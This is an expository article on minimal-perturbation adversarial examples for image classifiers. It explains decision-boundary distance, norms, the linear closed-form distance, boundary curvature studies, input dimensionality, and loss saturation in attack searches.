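# Minimal-Perturbation Adversarial Examples and the Decision Boundary Around an Input

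## Decision boundaries and the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gives a different answer. A minimal-perturbation adversarial example has the smallest alteration that changes the answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration changes pixel values, but the definitions apply to any input that can be described by a list of numbers. One early treatment dealt with spam email. Attackers want small changes because people are less likely to notice them. The size of the smallest change is also useful to defenders because it measures how close an input is to being misclassified.

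### Logits, margins and the boundary

A classifier takes an input vector x and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 greyscale handwritten digits, x holds 784 pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and there are ten logits.

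Most classifiers then turn the logits into class probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The logit margin is the logit of the current class minus the highest logit among the others, here 5 − 3 = 2. It is positive when the current class has the highest logit and zero on the decision boundary, where another class ties with it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where z_i(x) = z_j(x). Only the part of that set where no third class has a higher logit separates one answer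 from another.

The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that brings it to the decision boundary. This distance depends on both the margin and how fast the margin falls as the input changes, so neither the margin nor the top probability is enough to determine it. For example, doubling all the logits of the classifier above raises the margin from 2 to 4 and the top probability from 0.87 to 0.98, but every input keeps its class and the boundary does not move. A model can assign a probability of 98% to an input that lies right next to the boundary.

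To speak of a "smallest" change one needs a measure of size. Write δ for the change, so that the altered input is x + δ. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered entries, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) they come to 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count, but the name has stuck.)

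### Searching for a distance, or searching within a budget

The minimum-norm problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to two conditions: x + δ has a different predicted class from x, and x + δ is a valid input.

For images, "valid" normally means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem this way for all four norms, except that the model must assign x + δ a class other than the true one, whereas the version above requires a class other than the model's current prediction. The two definitions agree on every input the model classifies correctly, but the paper's definition gives a distance of zero for any input the model already misclassifies.

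Two classes tie at the decision boundary, so the classifier's answer there is ambiguous. An attack has to move the input just past the boundary to guarantee a new label, so a successful perturbation is always slightly larger than the distance to the boundary.

A fixed-budget attack turns the problem around. The attacker picks a size ε in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it:

minimise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ valid,

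where L is a loss that gets lower as the attack gets closer to its goal. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, sets the two definitions side by side and describes the minimum-norm problem as the harder one, because the search has to find a misclassified input and also shrink the change that produced it. Nothing in the fixed-budget problem rewards a smaller change. A success at ε = 0.5 establishes that the boundary distance is at most 0.5, and leaves open whether it is 0.49 or 0.01. An attacker could narrow this down by trying one budget after another, at the price of a fresh run each time.

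The practical case for measuring distances is that they answer the fixed-budget question at every budget at once, a point that *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes in favour of minimum-norm attacks. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every allowed change of size up to ε. An input survives exactly when its distance is larger than ε, so:

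robust accuracy at ε = (number of test inputs with distance above ε) / (number of test inputs)

Suppose five test inputs have distances 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, where the model misclassifies the input at distance 0 without any perturbation. Ordinary accuracy is then 80%. The five distances also determine robust accuracy at every budget, for example 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.35 and 20% at 0.5.

Paiton and colleagues did this with two real models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. They measured ℓ2 distances for 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both models classified all 100 images correctly.

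| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.40% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.72% |

Each percentage equals the share of the 100 images beyond that distance from the model's boundary, multiplied by the model's accuracy on unaltered images. For example, 54 images lay further than 0.1 from the ordinary model's boundary, and 54% of 95.25% is 51.43%. The ordinary model is more accurate than the other model without an attack, but far less accurate at a budget of 0.1. A test at 0.5 alone would show 0% for the ordinary model and 65% for the other, but not that the ordinary model had already lost nearly all its accuracy by 0.25.

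Comparisons among defended models have the same problem. When Scionis and colleagues re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Any such curve may still overstate robustness, because an attack finds a change that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. The size of that change is therefore an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, and a better search can only lower the curve.

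### The linear case

For a linear classifier no search is necessary, because the distance has an exact formula. With two classes, the difference between the logits is a single score

f(x) = w·x + b

where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. The sign of f(x) decides the class, and the boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −f(x).

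How much can a change of a given size move the score? Let ‖w‖\* stand for the largest value of w·u over all changes u of size 1. This quantity is the dual norm of w. A change of size s moves the score by at most s‖w‖\*, and it has to move it by |f(x)|, so s must be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*. A change that points in the best direction achieves this exactly. Hence:

boundary distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

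The dual norm depends on how one measures δ. If δ is measured in ℓ2, the dual is also ℓ2, and the best direction is along w. If δ is measured in ℓ∞, every entry can change by the full limit, so the best perturbation moves each one in whichever direction helps, and the dual is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. If δ is measured in ℓ1, the limit applies to the total change across all entries, so the best perturbation puts all of it on the entry with the largest absolute weight, and the dual is the ℓ∞ norm. The formula predates adversarial examples. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm to fit a plane between two sets of points. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) later made the same projection the basic step of an attack in *DeepFool*.

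Take f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at the point x = (3, 4), with no limits on valid inputs. The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weights (3, 4) have ℓ2 norm 5, ℓ1 norm 7 and ℓ∞ norm 4, which gives these distances and changes:

| Norm of the change | Distance | Minimising change | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 20/5 = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) |
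| ℓ1 | 20/4 = 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

The function f is zero at all three landing points. The points are different, and each change is the smallest only by its own measure. The ℓ2 change has a largest entry of 3.2, which is more than the ℓ∞ minimum of 20/7, and its entries add up to 5.6, which is more than the ℓ1 minimum of 5. The formula does not cover ℓ0, but altering one entry is enough here.

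Limits on valid inputs can make the formula wrong. Suppose neither coordinate may be negative. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ answers still hold because both of their coordinates are positive, but (3, −1) is no longer allowed. The smallest ℓ1 change now lowers x₂ by 4, to zero, and x₁ by 4/3. The ℓ1 distance rises from 5 to 16/3, and the ℓ0 count rises from one entry to two.

The three distances are similar in two dimensions but differ greatly in hundreds. Take an image with 784 pixels, weights of 0.1 or −0.1 throughout, and a score of 1. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the ℓ∞ distance is 1/78.4 (a shift of about 0.013 per pixel), the ℓ2 distance is about 0.36, and the ℓ1 distance is 10. No single pixel can move by 10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker who wants to change few pixels must move at least ten of them from one end of the scale to the other.

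With more than two classes, each rival class has its own flat boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap in logits by the dual norm of the difference in weights, then take the smallest. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. If the current class has a logit of 10, the boundary with a rival whose logit is 8 and whose weight difference has length 0.5 is 2/0.5 = 4 away in ℓ2. The boundary with a rival whose logit is 4 and whose weight difference has length 3 is closer, at 6/3 = 2, even though the logit gap is three times as large. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) applies the same ℓ2 formula to an input's class and each of its rivals.

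A neural network's logits are not linear in the input, and no such formula gives its boundary distances. Attacks on networks have to search, and many repeatedly treat the network as linear near the current point and apply the linear formula.

### Where the problem came from

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, posed the smallest-change problem for an adversary trying to get past a detector such as a spam filter. The classifier c labels an instance x as malicious, c(x) = 1, or as legitimate, c(x) = 0. A cost function a(x) records how much the adversary loses by using x in place of the version they would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost is

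MAC(c, a) = the minimum of a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0.

The cost function they studied most is a weighted ℓ1 norm, which multiplies the absolute change in each feature by a coefficient aᵢ and sums the results. For a linear classifier with continuous features, they showed that the adversary needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because changing it lowers the score most per unit of cost. With equal coefficients, this gives the ℓ1 answer in the example above, a change of −5 to x₂. If a₁ were 1 and a₂ were 2, the ratios would be 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and the adversary would do better to lower x₁ by 20/3, at a cost of 6.67 instead of 10.

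Lowd and Meek's adversary cannot see the classifier's weights. It starts with one malicious and one legitimate instance and can only submit further instances and observe their labels. For continuous features, they proved that the adversary can get within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost, where ε is a tolerance rather than a budget, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. For binary features with equal costs, they guaranteed a factor of 2. Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to any classifier, linear or not, for which one of the two regions is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They also showed that near-optimal evasion does not require reconstructing the boundary.

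Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took the problem to deep networks. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to the network giving x + r the label l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

This is a targeted attack, which pushes the input towards a particular class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so its minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima. Since the exact problem is hard, they minimised c|r| plus the network's loss for label l, and adjusted the weight c by a line search. This method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a network's loss is not, so the sizes they reported are upper bounds on the true minima.

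Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They reported distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for MNIST is the perturbation's ℓ2 norm divided by 28. Average distortion on MNIST ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or roughly 1.6 to 3.9 in ℓ2. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, it was 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.

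A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how much distortion was needed to change its answer. The network with the smallest average distortion, 0.058, misclassified only 1.64% of test images. The model with the largest, 0.14, was a linear one that Szegedy and colleagues had trained with an extreme penalty on its weights, and it misclassified 20%. A linear model with a light penalty had an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, although people had often read the findings as a flaw specific to deep networks.

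In the 0.058 network, the boundary was close to the inputs only in certain directions. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Changes that an optimiser had aimed at the boundary caused a 100% error rate at a fifth of the size of the 0.3 noise.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried the altered images on other networks. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set, and minimal changes made for the first caused errors in the second only 5.9% of the time. When they increased the size of the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused errors 2.7% of the time. This fits the geometry, because a minimal change stops just past one model's boundary, and another model's boundary may lie a little further along.

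Small changes still work on models much newer than those networks. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) ran fixed-budget targeted attacks on Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images and video, with full access to its internals. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the attacker's chosen object, answered that it was present and answered that the real object was not. With each pixel value changed by at most 4/255, they succeeded on 38.2% of image pairs. On video, they succeeded 35.9% of the time with a limit of 1/255.

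## The shape of the boundary near an input

Once an attack on a neural network has found a successful change of size R, the minimal perturbation cannot be larger than R, so the attack only has to search the ball of radius R around the input x. Two classifiers that agree on every input in this ball have the same boundary distance at x, even if they disagree everywhere else.

The decision boundary is usually very close to the input. For 98 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images that Paiton and colleagues tested on their ordinarily trained model, the boundary lay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25, while the cube of valid images measures about 55 from corner to opposite corner. An attacker needs to know which direction the boundary lies in from the input and how it curves there.

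### Why the shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle

If we measure the change in ℓ2 and the boundary is smooth near x + δ, the boundary point closest to x, then δ meets the boundary at a right angle. Moving from x + δ by a small step s in a unit direction v along the boundary changes the squared length from ‖δ‖² to about ‖δ‖² + 2s(δ·v). If δ·v were not zero, a small step one way or the other would make this smaller, and x + δ would not be the closest point. So δ·v must be zero for every direction v along the boundary.

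Gradients supply that direction. Write F = z_i − z_j for the margin of the current class i over a rival class j. Its gradient ∇F lists how fast F changes with each entry of the input. F stays at zero all along the boundary, so ∇F has no component along the surface and points straight across it. Hence

δ = −λ∇F(x + δ) for some positive number λ.

This formula uses the gradient at the landing point, which the attacker does not know yet, so the gradient at x serves as an estimate. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), the smallest ℓ2 change was (−2.4, −3.2), directly opposite the weights. For a network, the estimate is off by however much the gradient turns between x and the boundary. This turn generally shrinks as the search gets closer to the boundary, so it helps to recompute the gradient at every step.

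The rule that the smallest change meets the boundary at a right angle has exceptions. It applies to the ℓ2 norm, and for a linear classifier the smallest ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes generally do not point along the weights. If some pixels reach their limits at 0 or 1, only the changes to the other pixels have to follow the gradient. The rule can also fail in the many networks that use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and the closest point may lie on a crease that juts towards the input. For example, the boundary y = 1 + |t| is closest to the origin at its corner, and the shortest change meets neither piece at a right angle.

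### When a right angle is not enough

Put the input at the origin of a plane and let the boundary be the curve

y = r + κt²/2,

where t is the sideways position and κ is the curvature at t = 0. The boundary point straight ahead is at distance r, and the curve is level there, so the line to it makes a right angle. If κ is positive, the boundary bends away from the input on both sides. If κ is negative, it bends round the input. The squared distance from the origin to the curve is

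t² + (r + κt²/2)² = r² + (1 + κr)t² + κ²t⁴/4.

For small t the t² term dominates. If 1 + κr is positive, any sideways move increases the distance and t = 0 is a local minimum. If 1 + κr is negative, t = 0 is a local maximum. (If it is exactly zero the last term decides, and for this curve the point is still a minimum.)

When r = 2 and κ = −1, 1 + κr = −1. The squared distance is 4 − t² + t⁴/4, which is smallest at t² = 2, where it equals 3. The point straight ahead is at distance 2, but the points (√2, 1) and (−√2, 1) are closer, at √3, or about 1.73. The line from the origin meets the curve at a right angle at all three points, so on a smooth boundary a right angle is necessary but not sufficient for a point to be the nearest.

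A simple gradient attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary in this example. The margin is F = 2 − t²/2 − y, and its gradient at the origin is (0, −1), so the linear estimate leads to (0, 2). An attack that stopped there would report a distance 15% too large. The gradient at (0, 2) is also (0, −1), so comparing the two gradients would not reveal the error.

For a negative κ, the condition becomes r < 1/|κ|, which means the input must be closer to the boundary than the boundary's radius of curvature, the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. Paiton and colleagues state the same condition with the opposite sign for curvature. With n input entries, the boundary has n − 1 perpendicular directions, each with its own principal curvature. The condition must hold in all of them, so too negative a curvature in one direction rules out a candidate. If a true minimum lies at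 distance 0.1, no principal curvature at that point can be below −10. The test is only local, since a separate stretch of boundary may be closer.

### The curvature of trained networks

How curved are real boundaries? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured them on two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network, and published a revised account in 2018 as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. Both networks classified CIFAR-10 images. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers moved to the nearest boundary point they could find and computed the curvature there from the matrix H of second derivatives of F:

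κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖, for a direction v of length 1 along the boundary.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Fawzi and colleagues found that the large majority were close to zero, though they gave no exact count. A few were clearly not zero, and in those directions the boundary bent away from the image more than around it.

That imbalance made it possible to detect tampering. A minimally perturbed image sits just across the boundary, so the boundary's curvature has the opposite sign when measured from there. Using only the sign of the average curvature, Fawzi and colleagues distinguished original from perturbed images with 93% to 97% accuracy on the two networks. (Their text and table disagree about which group has which sign, but the groups separate either way.) On GoogLeNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy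 exceeded 95% with the best threshold. It dropped when they enlarged the perturbations, as expected, because the test relies on the boundary being very near. They did not test the method against an attacker trying to evade it.

Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formula behind these results. To keep only directions along the boundary, the Fawzi group multiplied H on both sides by I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix is a proper projection only if the gradient ∇F has length 1. Paiton and colleagues tested the formula on spheres, whose curvatures are known, and found large errors. They also reported errors for a version that rescales the gradient to length 1, but those seem to come from counting one value too many. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1, every true curvature is 10 and the reported mean error is 1. Nine correct values and one spurious zero, for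 the direction perpendicular to the surface, would give exactly that error. The Fawzi group excludes this direction by definition, so its numbers are sound if its code rescaled the gradient, a step missing from the printed formula.

The imbalance does not depend on the disputed formula. Paiton and colleagues derived their own formula and applied it to 50 images, using networks with smooth activation functions so that second derivatives exist everywhere. Near the images, the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks again tended to bend away, and adversarial training flattened them.

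### Curved directions and vulnerable directions

Fawzi and colleagues next tested whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that best summarised them. The boundary was also strongly curved along the leading shared directions near images they had not used. Noise confined to the 200 directions changed the network's predictions much more often than equally large noise outside them.

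They also measured what fraction of a perturbation's length falls within the 200 directions:

| Change to the image | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The figure for random noise matches chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.25. The figure for adversarial perturbations is far higher, which geometry alone does not guarantee. A minimal perturbation is perpendicular to every direction along the boundary at the point it reaches, including the curved ones. The overlap must therefore come from directions in which the boundary curves at other images.

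The link is only partial, however, since even on LeNet about 59% of the perturbation's squared length lies outside the curved directions (1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59). The measurements also do not establish that curvature causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training both flattens the boundary and moves it away from the input, which fits a causal link, but the training could equally produce each effect separately.

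They also found that, on networks trained on ImageNet, a random mixture of two images with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time, which fits the low score for differences between images. A class region can extend far towards other images and still end very close to each of them in a few directions.

The boundary can be close to an image in several perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues found the closest boundary point to each image, then the closest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had 50 perpendicular directions per image. On the ordinarily trained model, the boundary in the tenth direction was within 0.25 for 89% of the images and within 0.5 for all of them. On the adversarially trained model, it was within 0.5 for 28% of the images in the first direction and 4% in the tenth.

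These numbers mean that either the boundary curves around the image further out, or the boundaries of other classes lie close by on other sides. If there were only a single flat boundary, a line perpendicular to the shortest change would run parallel to it and never cross it. Paiton and colleagues take the result as evidence against an early suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated points.

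### How much boundary there is near the data

Distance and curvature describe the boundary at one point, whereas Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated how much boundary there is in a region. In 3,072 dimensions the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, and its "volume" is the equivalent of area. Their method uses a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939, which implies that, for small ε, the points within ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. To compare the boundaries of two networks, one therefore only needs to compare how often a random point falls within ε of each.

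Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points from small cubes around the training images. They counted a point as near the boundary if a single gradient step of 0.002 to 0.003 per pixel changed its label. The count is a lower bound because the step can miss a nearby boundary. The step size is a distance in ℓ∞, while Weyl's formula uses ℓ2. To relate the two distances, they proved that their ratio is nearly constant for random flat surfaces in high dimensions, and relied on the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that real decision boundaries are mostly flat.

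The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. The researchers varied dropout, a training method that randomly disables part of a network, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, with ten random initialisations at each setting. In convolutional networks, the boundary near the training data was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with one of the two optimisers, for example, the boundary was smallest at a dropout rate of 0.3 and accuracy peaked at about 0.4. By contrast, boundary volume measured halfway between classes mostly rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no stable pattern. Their best accuracy coincided with a minimum of one measure on some datasets and with a maximum of the other measure on another dataset.

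Burfitt and colleagues were studying generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. Their measure is a poor substitute for distance to the boundary, because a flat boundary right beside an image can have less area nearby than a crumpled one further off.

### Image size and boundary distance

One popular explanation for small boundary distances is that inputs have many dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI generators, for which the task was to name the generator. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four training or defence methods for each set of images at each size.

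They attacked each network with small gradient steps until the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE), or average squared change per entry, that was enough to change the label of 90% of the correctly classified images. The table gives the results for the most robust network at each size. I calculated the ℓ2 columns from the MSE as √(n × MSE), where n is the number of entries per image, 12,288 for the small colour images and 480,000 for the large ones.

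| Images | MSE at 64 | MSE at 400 | ℓ2 at 64 | ℓ2 at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.0000711 | 0.00000328 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The MSE fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples get easier to make as images get larger. That is right per pixel, but the ℓ2 distance to the boundary increased in all three rows.

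MSE seems the fairer measure for comparing images of different sizes. If each picture were enlarged just by copying pixels, and the classifier averaged the copies, the MSE would stay the same, while the ℓ2 distance would grow 6.25-fold, in proportion to the picture's width. The measured ℓ2 distances grew only 1.3- to 2.7-fold, so the boundary came closer relative to the size of the image. For some undefended networks, the ℓ2 distance itself shrank. On the AI-generated images, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16 for a standard ResNet-50.

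The study therefore supports the claim that larger inputs go with smaller distances per pixel, across many architectures and defences. It contradicts the best-known mathematical reason for expecting this. Take any region that fills less than half of a high-dimensional cube. The points of that region that lie far from the rest of the cube make up only a tiny share of the cube's volume. Shafahi and colleagues used this fact to prove that an input either gets the wrong label or lies within ε of the boundary with probability at least

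1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If a class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and more than 99% of its inputs would lie within an ℓ2 distance of 1, whatever the number of pixels.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class and wrote its volume as exp(−an). The theorem is informative at the perturbation sizes they observed only if a is below roughly 0.0003. For seeds, the average was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the theorem, though still true, implies nothing about these images. The boxes may be too small, because the team had to pad each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, rotations and similar edits, but hardly by enough to close such a gap.

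A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are tightly packed and far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not test the second condition, but a result from Burfitt and colleagues suggests that CIFAR-10 meets it. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.22 in some pixel. The training images therefore do not force the boundary to be close, since it could stay about 0.11 away from all of them in ℓ∞, about seven times the size of the 4/255 changes that fool current models.

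That leaves the data's structure and the networks themselves as possible causes, and the study's results do not distinguish between them. The study also did not test whether training leaves the boundary tilted at a shallow angle to the data. One result is evidence against the width of the network's input being the only cause. A classifier built on the image encoder CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, yet the MSE needed to fool it on food images still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and the largest pictures.

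## Choosing the norm, the loss and the target class

Before searching, the attacker chooses a norm to measure the change to the input, a loss to minimize, and a wrong class to target. The norm determines which change counts as smallest, so a different norm gives a different problem. The loss and target class affect only how well the search solves that problem, but a poor choice of either can make the search return a much larger change than necessary.

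### What each norm permits

Compare two changes to a 784-pixel MNIST digit. One turns a single black pixel white, and the other shifts every pixel by 0.01.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The single pixel is the smaller change in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the faint shift is smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. ℓ0 suits an attacker who controls a few entries completely, because the size of each change doesn't affect it. A limit on ℓ∞ lets every pixel move by up to that limit. ℓ1 counts each unit of change equally wherever it falls, while ℓ2 is based on the sum of squares, so one large change counts more than many small ones with the same total. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such measure matches human perception perfectly and take no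 position on which is best.

Colour images need a further convention for ℓ0. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, but in an earlier attack each value counted separately, so changing all three values of one pixel has size 1 under the first convention and 3 under the second.

Because valid pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at x_i can fall by at most x_i and rise by at most 1 − x_i. These limits matter most for ℓ0 and ℓ1, because minimal perturbations under these norms tend to change a few pixels by a large amount. They affect an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 only at pixels within 8/255 of 0 or 1.

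Stored images usually have only 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, pixel values change in steps of 1/255. Rounding to the nearest level can stop a very small perturbation from fooling the classifier. When that happens, Carlini and Wagner repair the perturbation by changing one pixel value at a time.

### Spreading out an ℓ1 change

For a linear classifier without range limits, the smallest ℓ1 change puts everything on one entry. Attacks on networks also tend to produce concentrated ℓ1 changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks depend on that concentration. They allowed any change δ that met three conditions:

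‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, and x + δ valid.

B is the usual ℓ1 budget and c is a cap on each entry. With c = 1 the cap has no effect, because no pixel can move by more than 1. Shirian and colleagues ran three ℓ1 attacks on six ordinarily trained models, which gave 18 settings. They used B = 4 for CIFAR and B = 20 for ImageNet. In each setting they lowered the cap in steps from 1 to 2/255 and picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

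That cap was never above 32/255. At the chosen caps, the median setting kept 97% of its success, while the largest single change fell by 80%. They chose the caps to keep at least 95% of the success, so the 97% partly reflects that choice. The main finding is how tight the caps could be. Their measure of how many entries the change is spread across, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled.

On ImageNet, one attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded on 89.0% of images with no cap on the change to each entry, and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Using the whole budget under that cap means changing at least 1,275 of the image's 150,528 entries, or less than 1%. The capped changes were more spread out and scored about 68% lower than the uncapped ones on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference.

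The linear case suggests why spreading the change over many entries increases the total change needed so little. When the change to each entry is capped, the attacker changes the entry with the largest weight up to the cap, then the entry with the next largest, and so on. If a thousand entries have nearly the same weight, using all of them is almost as efficient as using the best one.

The results differed for two models adversarially trained to resist small ℓ∞ changes. Against them, the same attack kept 95% of its success only without a cap. This makes sense, because a cap restricts the attack to the kind of change these models were trained to resist. Another attack kept that much of its success with a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet model, but it had fooled that model on only 6% of images to begin with.

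If the size of each entry in the perturbation is capped, the search has to enforce that cap from the start. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues took finished ℓ1 perturbations and clipped every entry to a magnitude of at most 16/255. One attack's success rate fell to 47% and another's to 4%, but both reached about 92% when they enforced the cap during the search. The search also has to enforce the valid input range and any other limit on the perturbation.

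The smallest perturbation an attack finds may not be the true minimum. On an ImageNet vision transformer, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap on the perturbation and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful changes.

### How class probabilities flatten out

A search follows the gradient of some loss. One candidate is the current class's probability, which the attacker wants to lower. Another is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, which most classifiers are trained to minimise and an untargeted attacker tries to raise. The third is the logit margin.

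Take a model with two classes and call the gap between their logits m. The current class then has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

and its derivative with respect to m is p(1 − p). The derivative of the cross-entropy, −ln p, has size 1 − p. The margin is m itself, so its derivative is always 1.

| Logit gap m | p | Derivative of p | Derivative of cross-entropy (size) | Derivative of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
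| 20 | 0.999999998 | 2×10⁻⁹ | 2×10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a gap of 20, the first two losses barely change with the input, which is called saturation. With two classes, all three gradients lie along the same line, so in exact arithmetic an attack that used only their direction would work the same with any of the three losses. In the usual 32-bit format, however, p rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, and software that then computes 1 − p gets zero.

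*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in undefended models too, in classifiers that detect marks on ballot papers. One common remedy, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling all the logits does not change the loss. A classifier with only two classes, mark and non-mark, has no third logit, so the ballot study used the margin alone.

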